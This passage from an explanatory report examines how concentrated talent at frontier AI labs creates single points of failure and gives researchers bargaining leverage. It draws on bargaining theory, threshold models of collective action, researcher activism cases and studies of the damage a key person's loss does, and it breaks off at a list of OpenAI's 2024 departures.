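# Single points of failure and employee leverage in AI labs

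## What do single points of failure and employee leverage mean in an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. Only a few exist, and together they employ most of the researchers who know how to build those models. That concentration may leave the whole field exposed to the judgement, quarrels or departure of a handful of people. It also gives scarce staff some power over the firms that need them, though the extent and scope of that power are less clear than their high pay suggests.

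In engineering, a single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine. In this field, it is a person, board or firm whose loss or bad decision would disable or redirect everything that depends on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of the seven can decide any ordinary question, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If those four misjudge something important, the public shareholders cannot outvote them. Key-person risk is a narrower term for the harm a firm would suffer if a particular leader or researcher left.

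Employee leverage is the ability of staff to change an employer's decision by making refusal damaging to the employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, dropped a planned donation of another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of OpenAI's researchers criticised the group in public. The sequence fits the definition, but, as with most claims about staff power, it does not prove that the criticism was the cause. Executives rarely admit that staff pressure moved them, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources also pointed to political backlash and safety incidents, which were pushing executives in the same direction.

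### Why the two share a cause

Single points of failure and employee leverage both start from scarce skill. In September 2026, OpenAI described its research process as a loop in which researchers design improvements, write tests of model performance, build the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. If only five people in a company can do one of those steps well, the company depends on those five, whatever their formal rank.

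A frontier model can cost upwards of $100 million to train, and one person who improves the training method may save an eight-figure sum in computing, according to headhunters cited by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. On this account, a lab bids for a researcher according to what it would lose if a rival hired that person. The premium therefore depends on which job is currently the bottleneck, and it would shift to another job if the bottleneck did, even if the researcher stayed in the same role. Nobody has tested the commentator's model, but it explains why pay can far exceed what a person's past output would justify.

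The same scarcity also affects the whole field, because when a few firms hire most of the people with a rare skill, everyone who cares about the technology's progress or safety depends on those firms. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies that hire from one small pool while investing in each other and renting from the same cloud providers. A researcher who leaves one lab usually joins another, so a departure can hurt a firm badly while hardly changing what the field as a whole can do. A single firm's bad decision matters to the field only to the extent that other firms cannot or will not act differently.

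Money is a barrier to entry, as well as skill. Former OpenAI staff have founded a string of companies, but Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) suggests that the money required gives reason to doubt many will reach the frontier.

### The frontier labs in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts five top labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. Google and Meta own the labs that bear their names. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI and went public in June 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI.

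The five companies listed are the leaders at one date, and other firms can do much of the same work somewhat later. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

None of these labs appears to publish how many researchers it employs. The most reliable figure for total staff comes from Anthropic's share registration, which put its workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The best available figure for OpenAI is from March 2026, when the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported 4,500 employees and a plan for 8,000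 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify that report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI at 770 employees and Anthropic at 300 in late 2023.

Those totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the labs' public vacancies in early March 2026 and classed 12% of Anthropic's and 7% of OpenAI's as research, and 31% and 28% as sales and related work. But vacancies reflect whom a company wants to hire next, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. The totals are also uncertain, because Epoch AI warns that a headcount reported in the press may be months old.

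Meta's turnover gives another rough check on the size of research staffs. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count from a source called People in AI, according to which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, so it must have employed at least 785. The same count has Anthropic's research group growing by about 150%, with a median tenure so far of only 0.8 years. The short tenure follows largely from the growth, because at least six in ten members of a group that grows by 150% in a year are newcomers. A reasonable guess from all this, though only a guess, is that OpenAI and Anthropic each have a research staff somewhere between several hundred and the low thousands. Fewer still work on safety, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

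Figures for pay are more plentiful and no more reliable. They measure different things:

- **Average stock pay.** OpenAI's came to $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a workforce of about 4,000. The Wall Street Journal worked this out from financial records, and Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out*, relays it.
- **Annual pay near the top.** Some leading OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year in 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*.
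- **A senior executive's package.** Leaked details give Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, a $1 million salary plus bonuses and equity worth up to $150 million over five years, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Career* (2026).
- **The largest reported offer.** Meta offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch a package that might have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. He refused, joined some months later on undisclosed terms, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving, according to JRJ's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal.

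The largest pay figures are maximums that depend on future share prices, and the parties dispute some of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making very large offers in 2025, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

Equity further complicates employee leverage because its value on paper is not cash. Vested equity means shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. At the end of June 2026, outstanding stock options in Anthropic let their holders buy shares for $98.2 billion less than the shares were worth, and about half of that gain came from vested options. Holders of private shares can turn them into cash mainly through a tender offer, an arranged sale like the one Anthropic completed in April 2026 for about $4.66 billion. When Anthropic listed, employees other than the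 founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). One private marketplace estimates that 598 employees hold at least $100 million each, a figure that Dagens PS's *5 oväntade detaljer bakom Anthropics rekordnotering* flags as unverified. Employees with that much wealth can afford to quit on principle, while colleagues whose equity has yet to vest may lose a great deal by quitting.

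### Who holds formal authority

A board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can approve or block the company's largest decisions. A controlling shareholder, with more than half of the votes, can decide any ordinary shareholder vote. A nonprofit parent, such as the foundation that controls OpenAI, can choose and replace the subsidiary's directors, and it must serve a charitable purpose when it does so.

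Companies can also split these powers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders keep their majority in ordinary shareholder votes. The trust does not run daily operations, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026). Directors and shareholders can order a training run to start or stop, but they need staff to carry out the order, and this gives staff leverage.

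### Exit and voice

When an organisation disappoints people, they can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. These terms are now standard.

A group of OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei left because they feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. They founded Anthropic as a rival in 2021, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Their exit proved hard to undo. In November 2023 Amodei turned down a proposal to merge the two companies, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). It is less clear whether leaving helped their cause, since it gave them a lab of their own but also removed them from the arguments inside OpenAI and added another competitor to the race.

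Employers can make it harder to leave. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to agreements that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it keeps paying their salaries. Labs also differ in how well they keep staff. Nolan cites a 2025 finding by the venture capital firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

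Employees usually exercise voice through argument, internal petitions and public letters. Anthropic also gives them a formal vote, which is rarer. As thezvi reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Class E shares let employees vote on certain special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Leaving and objecting often work together, because an objection carries more weight when the objector could plausibly leave. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, so his case had the support of people the company still needed.

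### Three kinds of leverage that people confuse

**One star's threat to leave** has force because replacing that person is expensive and the company fears strengthening a rival. Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a single month, according to Axios. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more to keep researchers from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. A firm can respond to this kind of threat with money, computing power or freedom to choose projects, without changing its policies. Huge pay is therefore good evidence that employees have power over their own terms of employment, but not that they have power over what the company does.

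**A group's threat to leave** works because a lab cannot replace a large part of its technical staff at once at any price. Many people must agree to make the threat and share a demand, and it helps if they have somewhere to go. The most prominent case is November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. A group can also leave without making a threat. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had brought 20 people from the company into her new venture before she announced it in 2025. OpenAI lost staff but had nothing to concede, because the departing employees made no demand.

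**Public objection** doesn't require anyone to leave. It puts pressure on the employer through outsiders, since recruits may choose another lab, customers may worry and lawmakers may act. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a 2026 petition on "pacing the frontier", meaning a slower and more deliberate advance in AI capabilities. Such pressure harms the employer slowly and in ways that are hard to measure, so it is easier to ignore than multiple resignations. Speaking out can also harm the employees who do it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi read the dismissals as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. OpenAI said the employees had breached the trust that keeps its systems safe.

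In practice the three run into one another. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers, which amounts to saying that public objection today may become a set of individual departures next year. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the main cases are these:

- **2018:** Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decides not to renew it.
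- **2021:** Researchers who left OpenAI over safety found Anthropic.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, and he returns within days after the staff threaten to leave.
- **June 2024:** Current and former employees of frontier labs publish the "right to warn" letter, which calls for protection for staff who raise concerns about risk.
- **Summer 2025:** Meta tries to buy its way back to the frontier with record offers to individual researchers.
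- **2026:** Anthropic clashes with senior US officials, and its researchers complicate the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **1 October 2026:** OpenAI dismisses the three employees.

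## Why does scarcity give staff bargaining power?

Suppose that losing a certain researcher would cost a lab 10 and that she could earn 4 elsewhere. Any pay between 4 and 10 leaves both sides better off than parting, so there is a gain of 6 to divide. In the simplest theory of bargaining the two sides split it equally. She gets 4 + ½ × (10 − 4) = 7, and the lab keeps 3. The general rule is:

pay = outside option + ½ × (cost to the lab of her exit − outside option)

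An employee's outside option is what she would get if the talks failed. The lab's outside option is to carry on without her, and the rule accounts for this by counting only what the lab would lose if she left.

Scarcity raises both numbers in the rule. When few people can do a job, the lab loses more if one of them leaves, and rival labs will pay more to hire her. If the lab could replace her the next day with someone just as good for 4, her exit would cost it only 4, and she would get 4 however good her work was. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) takes a similar idea from labour economics, that bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side by refusing to agree, and to avoid or absorb one's own.

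### Ten researchers and one lab

In this invented example, ten equally good researchers work at a lab that is worth 100 × √(n/10) when n of them stay. It is worth 100 with all ten, about 95 with nine, about 71 with five and nothing with none. None of the researchers has another offer. The share of the 100 they can get depends heavily on how they bargain.

If each of the ten employees bargains alone, she can threaten only her own exit, which would cut the lab's value from 100 to 94.9. She gets half of the lost 5.1, or about 2.6, so all ten together get about 26.

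That sum assumes that the other nine would go on working for the same pay after she left. In practice they could ask for more, because each of them would now be harder to lose. Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, worked out what happens if every exit reopens the bargain with those who remain, and they published the theory in 1996 as *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*. Their method starts with the smallest possible staff and builds up:

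- **One researcher.** Her exit would cost the lab its whole value of 31.6, so she gets half, 15.8.
- **Two researchers.** If one left, the lab would lose 13.1 in value and would also have to raise the other's pay to 15.8. The only pay that splits the gain equally is 9.6 each.
- **Ten researchers.** The same steps give 3.76 each for a staff of nine and 3.54 each for a staff of ten. One exit from the full team would cost the lab 5.1 in value and about 2 in raises for the other nine, and half of that total is 3.54.

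The ten researchers now get about 35 between them. A quicker way to get the same answer is to average what the lab would be worth with each number of researchers from 0 to 10, which gives the amount the lab keeps, 64.6.

Stole and Zwiebel also described a sequence of talks meant to produce this equal division, but Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in the proof. In that sequence the firm settles with its workers one at a time, and the earlier ones get more. An extra dollar for the first worker costs the firm less than a dollar, because it then pays the later ones less. Pay becomes equal again if a worker who rejects an offer has to go to the back of the queue. The figure of 35 is therefore still a stable division, but equally good researchers could end up with different pay because some negotiated earlier.

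If the ten bargain as one group, they can threaten to take away the whole 100, and they get half of it, 50.

Now suppose a rival offers to hire the whole team for 80, as Microsoft offered to take on OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Under the splitting rule, the team gets 80 + ½ × (100 − 80) = 90. This rule makes sense if every rejected proposal carries some risk that the talks will collapse and leave both sides with their outside options. Some economists think an outside offer matters only if the person would really take it. On that view, the team would have got 50 without the rival, so the lab has to match the 80 but pay no more. If the rival offered only 40, the team would get 70 under the splitting rule but still 50 on the second view.

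Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions in *An outside option experiment* and found that the second performed well against the conventional one. This favours 80 over 90, although bargaining in a laboratory game is much simpler than negotiating with an AI company. It also suggests that a researcher gains little by mentioning an offer that everyone knows she would refuse.

### When acting together pays

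The ten employees get more by bargaining as a group because they can do one another's work. The lab loses only 5.1 when one of them leaves, and ten such losses add up to 51, but if all ten leave together, the lab can do nothing and loses 100.

The opposite holds when workers need each other. Stole and Zwiebel compared two firms that each have two workers and produce 6 in total. The workers have no other job to go to. In one firm, the first worker adds 4 and the second adds 2. Between them, they get 2.67 if they bargain separately and 3 if they form a union. In the other firm, the first worker adds 2 and the second adds 4, because neither can do much alone. This pair get 3.33 separately and 3 as a union. Horn and Wolinsky found the same pattern for groups of workers in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988). The groups organise together if they can replace one another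 and separately if they can't.

A frontier lab contains both kinds of relationship. Two members of a large training team can cover for each other, but neither can easily replace the people who build the computing infrastructure, and a training run needs both. If the theory is right, the members of the large team would gain by bargaining together, while a few people at a bottleneck could get more by bargaining alone. This is a problem for organisers, because the people whose departure would hurt the lab most would have the least financial reason to join a group.

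Employers can respond by hiring more people than they need. In another of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, a firm with n workers produces 10 × √n, following the same curve as the lab above, and each worker could earn 1 elsewhere. The firm would hire 25 people if it could pay the going wage, but it hires 44 if it has to bargain with each of them, because every extra worker makes the others easier to lose. It keeps hiring until pay falls to what workers could earn elsewhere, which eliminates their bargaining premium.

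Staff keep a premium only where the employer cannot find or train enough extra people. In the same model, the firm prefers methods in which the first few workers produce most of the output, even if those methods are somewhat less efficient. AI that can do researchers' work might weaken staff's bargaining power in a similar way.

### Why groups often fail to act

The figure of 50 depends on all ten leaving together. Each may prefer to wait and see whether the others go first, because someone who protests almost alone is easy to punish and achieves little.

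*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple model of this hesitation. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she expects to gain more than she risks by joining. Her threshold is a poor guide to her opinions, since she can agree entirely with a protest and still have a high threshold because she has a lot to lose.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, and he listed strikes among the model's other uses. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of people who must act before they join in. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window,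 but nobody joins in because everybody else is waiting for at least two people to act.

The two crowds are almost identical, yet an observer would probably conclude that one was full of radicals and the other full of law-abiding citizens. Someone who inferred from a failed petition that a lab's employees were content could make the same mistake.

Whether a protest spreads can depend as much on luck as on opinion. Granovetter imagined a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and drew random crowds of 100 from it. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody who will act first, and another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody ready to follow. So just over half produce at most one rioter. Two labs could recruit from the same pool and have the same dispute with management, and one might see a mass protest while the other saw almost none.

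Close-knit workplaces may not be easier to mobilise. If people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, someone with a threshold of 50% may join after only 48 of 100 people have acted, provided that enough of the 48 are her friends. But friends who have not acted also count double, which can hold back the next person in line. When Granovetter's team added friendships to a simulated crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result was a single rioter.

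Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter did not test his model against real events. They also question the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people occasionally acted too early or held back too long. This small amount of randomness made a protest much less likely to stall because of one missing person, and it could start a protest in a group with no natural leader. So Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how fragile collective action is, but it still explains why a shared opinion is not enough to make people act together. It also gives organisers a reason to collect signatures privately and publish them only when they have many, so that nobody has to be seen acting alone.

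### What AI researchers achieved between 2013 and 2019

Despite these obstacles, AI researchers have sometimes acted together and got results. Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, studied three groups of cases.

The first concerned weapons that select and kill targets without human control. Researchers supported a campaign for an international ban, and 4,500 AI and robotics specialists signed an open letter in 2015 or later. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing such weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The campaign put autonomous weapons on the agenda of international arms-control talks but did not win a ban.

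Other researchers campaigned more generally for safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter on the subject after a conference in 2015. New research centres followed, along with the Partnership on AI, which brought together over 90 companies and non-profits.

The remaining cases were disputes inside technology companies, mostly at Google in 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven before Google gave up the project. Others opposed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end Google's practice of forcing full-time staff to take disputes to private arbitration. Protests at several companies against work for US immigration agencies were less clearly successful.

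Belfield analysed these events using two frameworks. The first treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what governments should do about it. Nuclear strategists were such a community before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. These experts tend to persuade when the issue is new and uncertain, and when they have access to decision-makers and good data, get involved early, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought these conditions had broadly favoured the AI community, but expected its influence to shrink as AI became more familiar and more political.

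The other framework treats AI staff as workers who bargain with an employer. Most conditions favoured them here too. Skilled staff were hard to replace, and several had already resigned over matters of principle. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Bad publicity also does more damage to companies that sell to the public, so Google is more exposed than Palantir, which depends on a few large clients. The main disadvantages were that few technology workers belonged to unions and that non-disclosure agreements could stop people from speaking even after they had left.

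Belfield concluded that success depended on a coherent shared culture and on high demand for a limited supply of talent. This fits the theory well, because scarcity makes a threat more damaging to the employer and a shared culture makes it more likely that enough people will join. But Belfield chose the cases as illustrations and did not compare them systematically with failures. Both conditions were present in every case, so the study cannot show which mattered more, or whether managers gave in mainly because of bad publicity.

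Later events suggest that scarcity alone is not enough. In 2018, AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI's average stock pay in 2025 was at least three times as much. The two figures cover different groups of people, but they leave little doubt that demand for talent had grown. Yet Reis (2025), who repeats Belfield's explanation in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, judged that resistance among AI workers seemed to have lessened in recent years, citing signs that companies were taking on more military work with less opposition. The 2026 petition on pacing the frontier suggests that resistance has since revived.

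A weaker shared culture may explain part of the lull. Belfield warned that a larger community might be less cohesive because its members would not all have spent years at the same small conferences. Most of Anthropic's employees, for example, have joined since the end of 2024.

### Policy, visas, equity and loyalty

The bargaining models are about dividing money, but the protests Belfield studied were mostly about what companies should do. Suppose the ten researchers in the example want their lab to give up a military contract worth 30. One researcher acting alone can get at most 3.5 in pay, so even if she offered to work for nothing, the lab would do better to keep the contract and let her go. The ten together can get 50, so if they cared enough, they could accept 20 in pay in exchange for the lab cancelling the contract. Acting together roughly doubles their pay at best, but it also gives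 them some influence over policy, which none of them would have alone.

Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power". The most sought-after researchers plainly have that power over their pay, but researchers' power over policy depends more on persuasion, which Hassabis also mentioned and which these models leave out.

Staff also find it harder to agree on policy than on pay. Everyone would like higher pay, but some may support a military contract, and the lab can offer money to those who care least about it. Belfield considered it an open question whether researchers would stay united on military work.

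Staff have an easier task when they only want to stop something. Belfield suggests that military AI in the United States needs the consent of the government, company managers and employees, so employees can block it by refusing to take part. They don't have to resign or agree on an alternative. This works only while the company cannot give the project to other people, and another company may still accept the contract. Employees sometimes win positive commitments too. Belfield notes that staff groups largely drove American companies' public support for LGBT rights, though a public statement probably cost those companies much less than cancelling a profitable project would.

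Visas and unvested equity both give researchers more to lose by leaving. A researcher who quits may lose the right to stay in the country, or shares she would have received by staying another year. If each of the ten researchers would lose 2 by leaving, then under the splitting rule the pay of one who bargains alone falls from 2.6 to 1.6, and the whole group's share falls from 50 to 40. Such losses should also make people slower to join a protest. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a researcher on a work visa is in a similar position. A rival can replace lost shares with a signing bonus, but would find it harder to remove the uncertainty about a visa.

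These costs vary widely within one company, because some employees are already rich while others still have their equity to earn. In Granovetter's model, such inequality can make joint action easier. He took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. When it was below about 12, no more than six or so people acted. Just above that point nearly all of them did, because the wider spread included enough people willing to go first. A few wealthy employees who can afford to take the first risk might therefore matter far out of proportion to their number, although nobody has measured the thresholds of a lab's staff.

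Loyalty is harder to quantify. Hirschman discussed it alongside exit and voice because people who feel attached to an organisation may stay and argue when others would leave. Its effect on leverage depends on what employees are loyal to. Those devoted to a chief executive may find it easy to threaten to resign in support of him but very hard to use that threat against him. Those who joined for a lab's stated mission may accept lower pay than a rival would offer, but more money is less likely to satisfy them if they come to believe the lab has abandoned that mission.

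## How much damage does a key departure do?

The bargaining rule depends on what a lab would lose if a researcher left, and the examples so far have assumed a figure for that loss. Nobody appears to have measured it at a frontier lab. Economists have measured similar losses for life scientists, inventors and chief executives, usually by studying people who died or fell ill.

### Why economists study sudden deaths

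Comparing a team's output before and after a resignation is a poor way to measure how much the person mattered, because it would attribute to the departure the effects of whatever prompted it. Researchers may leave because a project is going badly, in which case the team's output might have fallen anyway. They may also leave after a quarrel that drives out their colleagues too, or because a rival hires them after noticing that their work is about to succeed.

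Sudden deaths mostly avoid this problem, because their timing is unrelated to how the work is going. Economists still have to estimate what would have happened without the death, since people's output also changes as they age. They usually do this by comparing the change in output with the change in a similar group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that scientists who lost a star co-author published 5 papers a year before the death and 4.4 afterwards, while similar scientists whose star co-author lived went from 5 to 4.8. The first group would probably have fallen to 4.8 anyway, so the death reduced their output by 0.4 papers a year, or about 8%.

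Estimates based on deaths may exaggerate how much collaborators lose when a colleague resigns. A colleague's unwritten knowledge is lost when they die, but someone who changes jobs can still answer a question or start a new project with former colleagues. These estimates also miss the harm to a firm when a departing employee joins a competitor and makes it stronger.

### When a star scientist dies

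*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. It traced 5,267 of their co-authors at American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors had not died.

The co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The main comparison with the matched group gave 8.2%. Each star had about 47 co-authors in the sample, so if they were equally productive, an 8.2% drop meant losing the output of nearly four of them, in addition to the star's own work.

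The damage became statistically significant only three or four years after the death, and Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of recovery. They suggest the damage was delayed because co-authors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while and because a typical research grant lasted three to five years.

The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. On average they had last published with the star more than nine years before the death, so most were not in the middle of a joint project. Those who worked on topics similar to the star's suffered more. The loss was no greater when the star had recently helped to award research grants, which counts against the idea that stars help their colleagues mainly through connections.

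A field can do well after a star scientist dies, even if the star's collaborators do badly. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields to 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a death, the star's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, but everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, total output rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

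People from outside the subfield wrote most of the extra papers. They drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited work. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the leading figure's close collaborators still had influence over funding or journals.

About half of these 452 people died after a long illness. Those deaths are weaker evidence of cause than sudden ones because colleagues could prepare, but the number of papers by outsiders rose after both kinds. A more serious limitation for AI labs is that life scientists mostly work in small, fairly independent groups. The economists warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few very large teams. Frontier AI is much closer to particle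 physics in this respect, because an outsider with a better idea about training large models still needs a great deal of computing power.

### When an inventor loses a collaborator

Evidence from companies is more directly relevant, and suggests that employers cope with a loss better than close collaborators do. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) combines American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It compares 14,150 of their former co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors were the same age and had applied for as many patents, but had survived.

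Eight years after the death, the bereaved inventors were earning 4% less, or about $7,000 a year. Their patents, weighted by later citations, were down by 15%. The effect was stronger for pairs who had worked together intensively, and most of it came from patents they could no longer produce together. These pairs had built up what Jaravel and colleagues call team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge useful only with a particular partner.

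When an inventor died, other inventors at the same firm suffered no significant harm. They filed slightly more patents afterwards, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources. The main test covered firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where the effect of one death should be easiest to detect, and the full sample gave similar results.

*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) found something similar after 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany. The inventors' collaborators became moderately less productive on average, but those with the same employer as the inventor did not. These colleagues were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

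Poege and colleagues explain the promotions as a result of bargaining power. A company that needs to fill a gap quickly depends more on the people who already understand the project, and it may give them better conditions or more resources. In Stole and Zwiebel's model, too, each exit makes the remaining workers harder to lose. The promotions came before any effect on productivity, so they were not simply rewards for better work. However, some may have happened only because a senior job had become vacant, and promotions were more common when the dead inventor had been senior.

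Most of these inventors were not stars, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of losing someone like OpenAI's former chief scientist. But they suggest that a company can lose an ordinary member of a research team without much lasting damage, as long as people who know the work remain. If a whole team leaves, nobody who knows the work remains to take it over.

### Chief executives and the Nvidia episode

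Chief executives may be harder to do without. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to study what happened when chief executives were hospitalized. A hospital stay takes a chief executive away temporarily without changing who runs the company, so the researchers could compare the same firm under the same person with more and less of that person's attention.

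"Do CEOs Matter? Evidence from Hospitalization Events" found that chief executives' hospital stays had a significant effect on their firms' profitability and investment. The effect was larger for younger chief executives and in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

Frontier labs resemble the firms in which the boss mattered most, because they are growing fast and depend on skilled people. But they are much larger than the Danish companies, which INSEAD, the business school where Bennedsen worked, describes as small and medium-sized. A resignation also differs from a hospital stay, because a board can give a successor full authority, while nobody fully takes over from a boss who will be back in two weeks.

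Investors reacted on a far larger scale when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026. He had run the company, which dominates the market for AI chips, for 33 years. He resigned after news reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026). The Chinese government denied the spying allegations. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to take him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to do so.

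Nvidia lost about $1.2 trillion in market value during Jensen Huang's absence, and its shares rose 31.5% on his return, according to Mint's *From Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs* (2026), which took the first figure from Bloomberg. Investors clearly thought that Huang mattered, but other news arrived at the same time, so the $1.2 trillion doesn't measure his value to the company.

While Jensen Huang was away, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping one type of licensed chip to China, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026). When he returned, the board announced that senior US officials had given it reason to believe he posed no national security risk. That assurance could have raised the share price by itself. A share price also reflects investors' expectations, and eleven days were too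 few to show whether Nvidia would design worse chips without him.

The episode did show how quickly outsiders can put pressure on a board. President Trump publicly urged Nvidia to rehire Huang, and Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) describes an open letter with more than 100,000 digital signatures. At OpenAI in 2023, much of the pressure to bring Altman back came from the company's own staff.

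### OpenAI's departures

OpenAI has lost more prominent researchers than any other frontier lab, so it is the best test of whether such losses slow a lab down. The group that left to found Anthropic included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped show that models improve predictably with more computing power, also became co-founders.

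OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The departures may have caused some of the nearly three-year gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 was also much more expensive to train. OpenAI still led the field in 2023.

A second wave of departures came in 2024:

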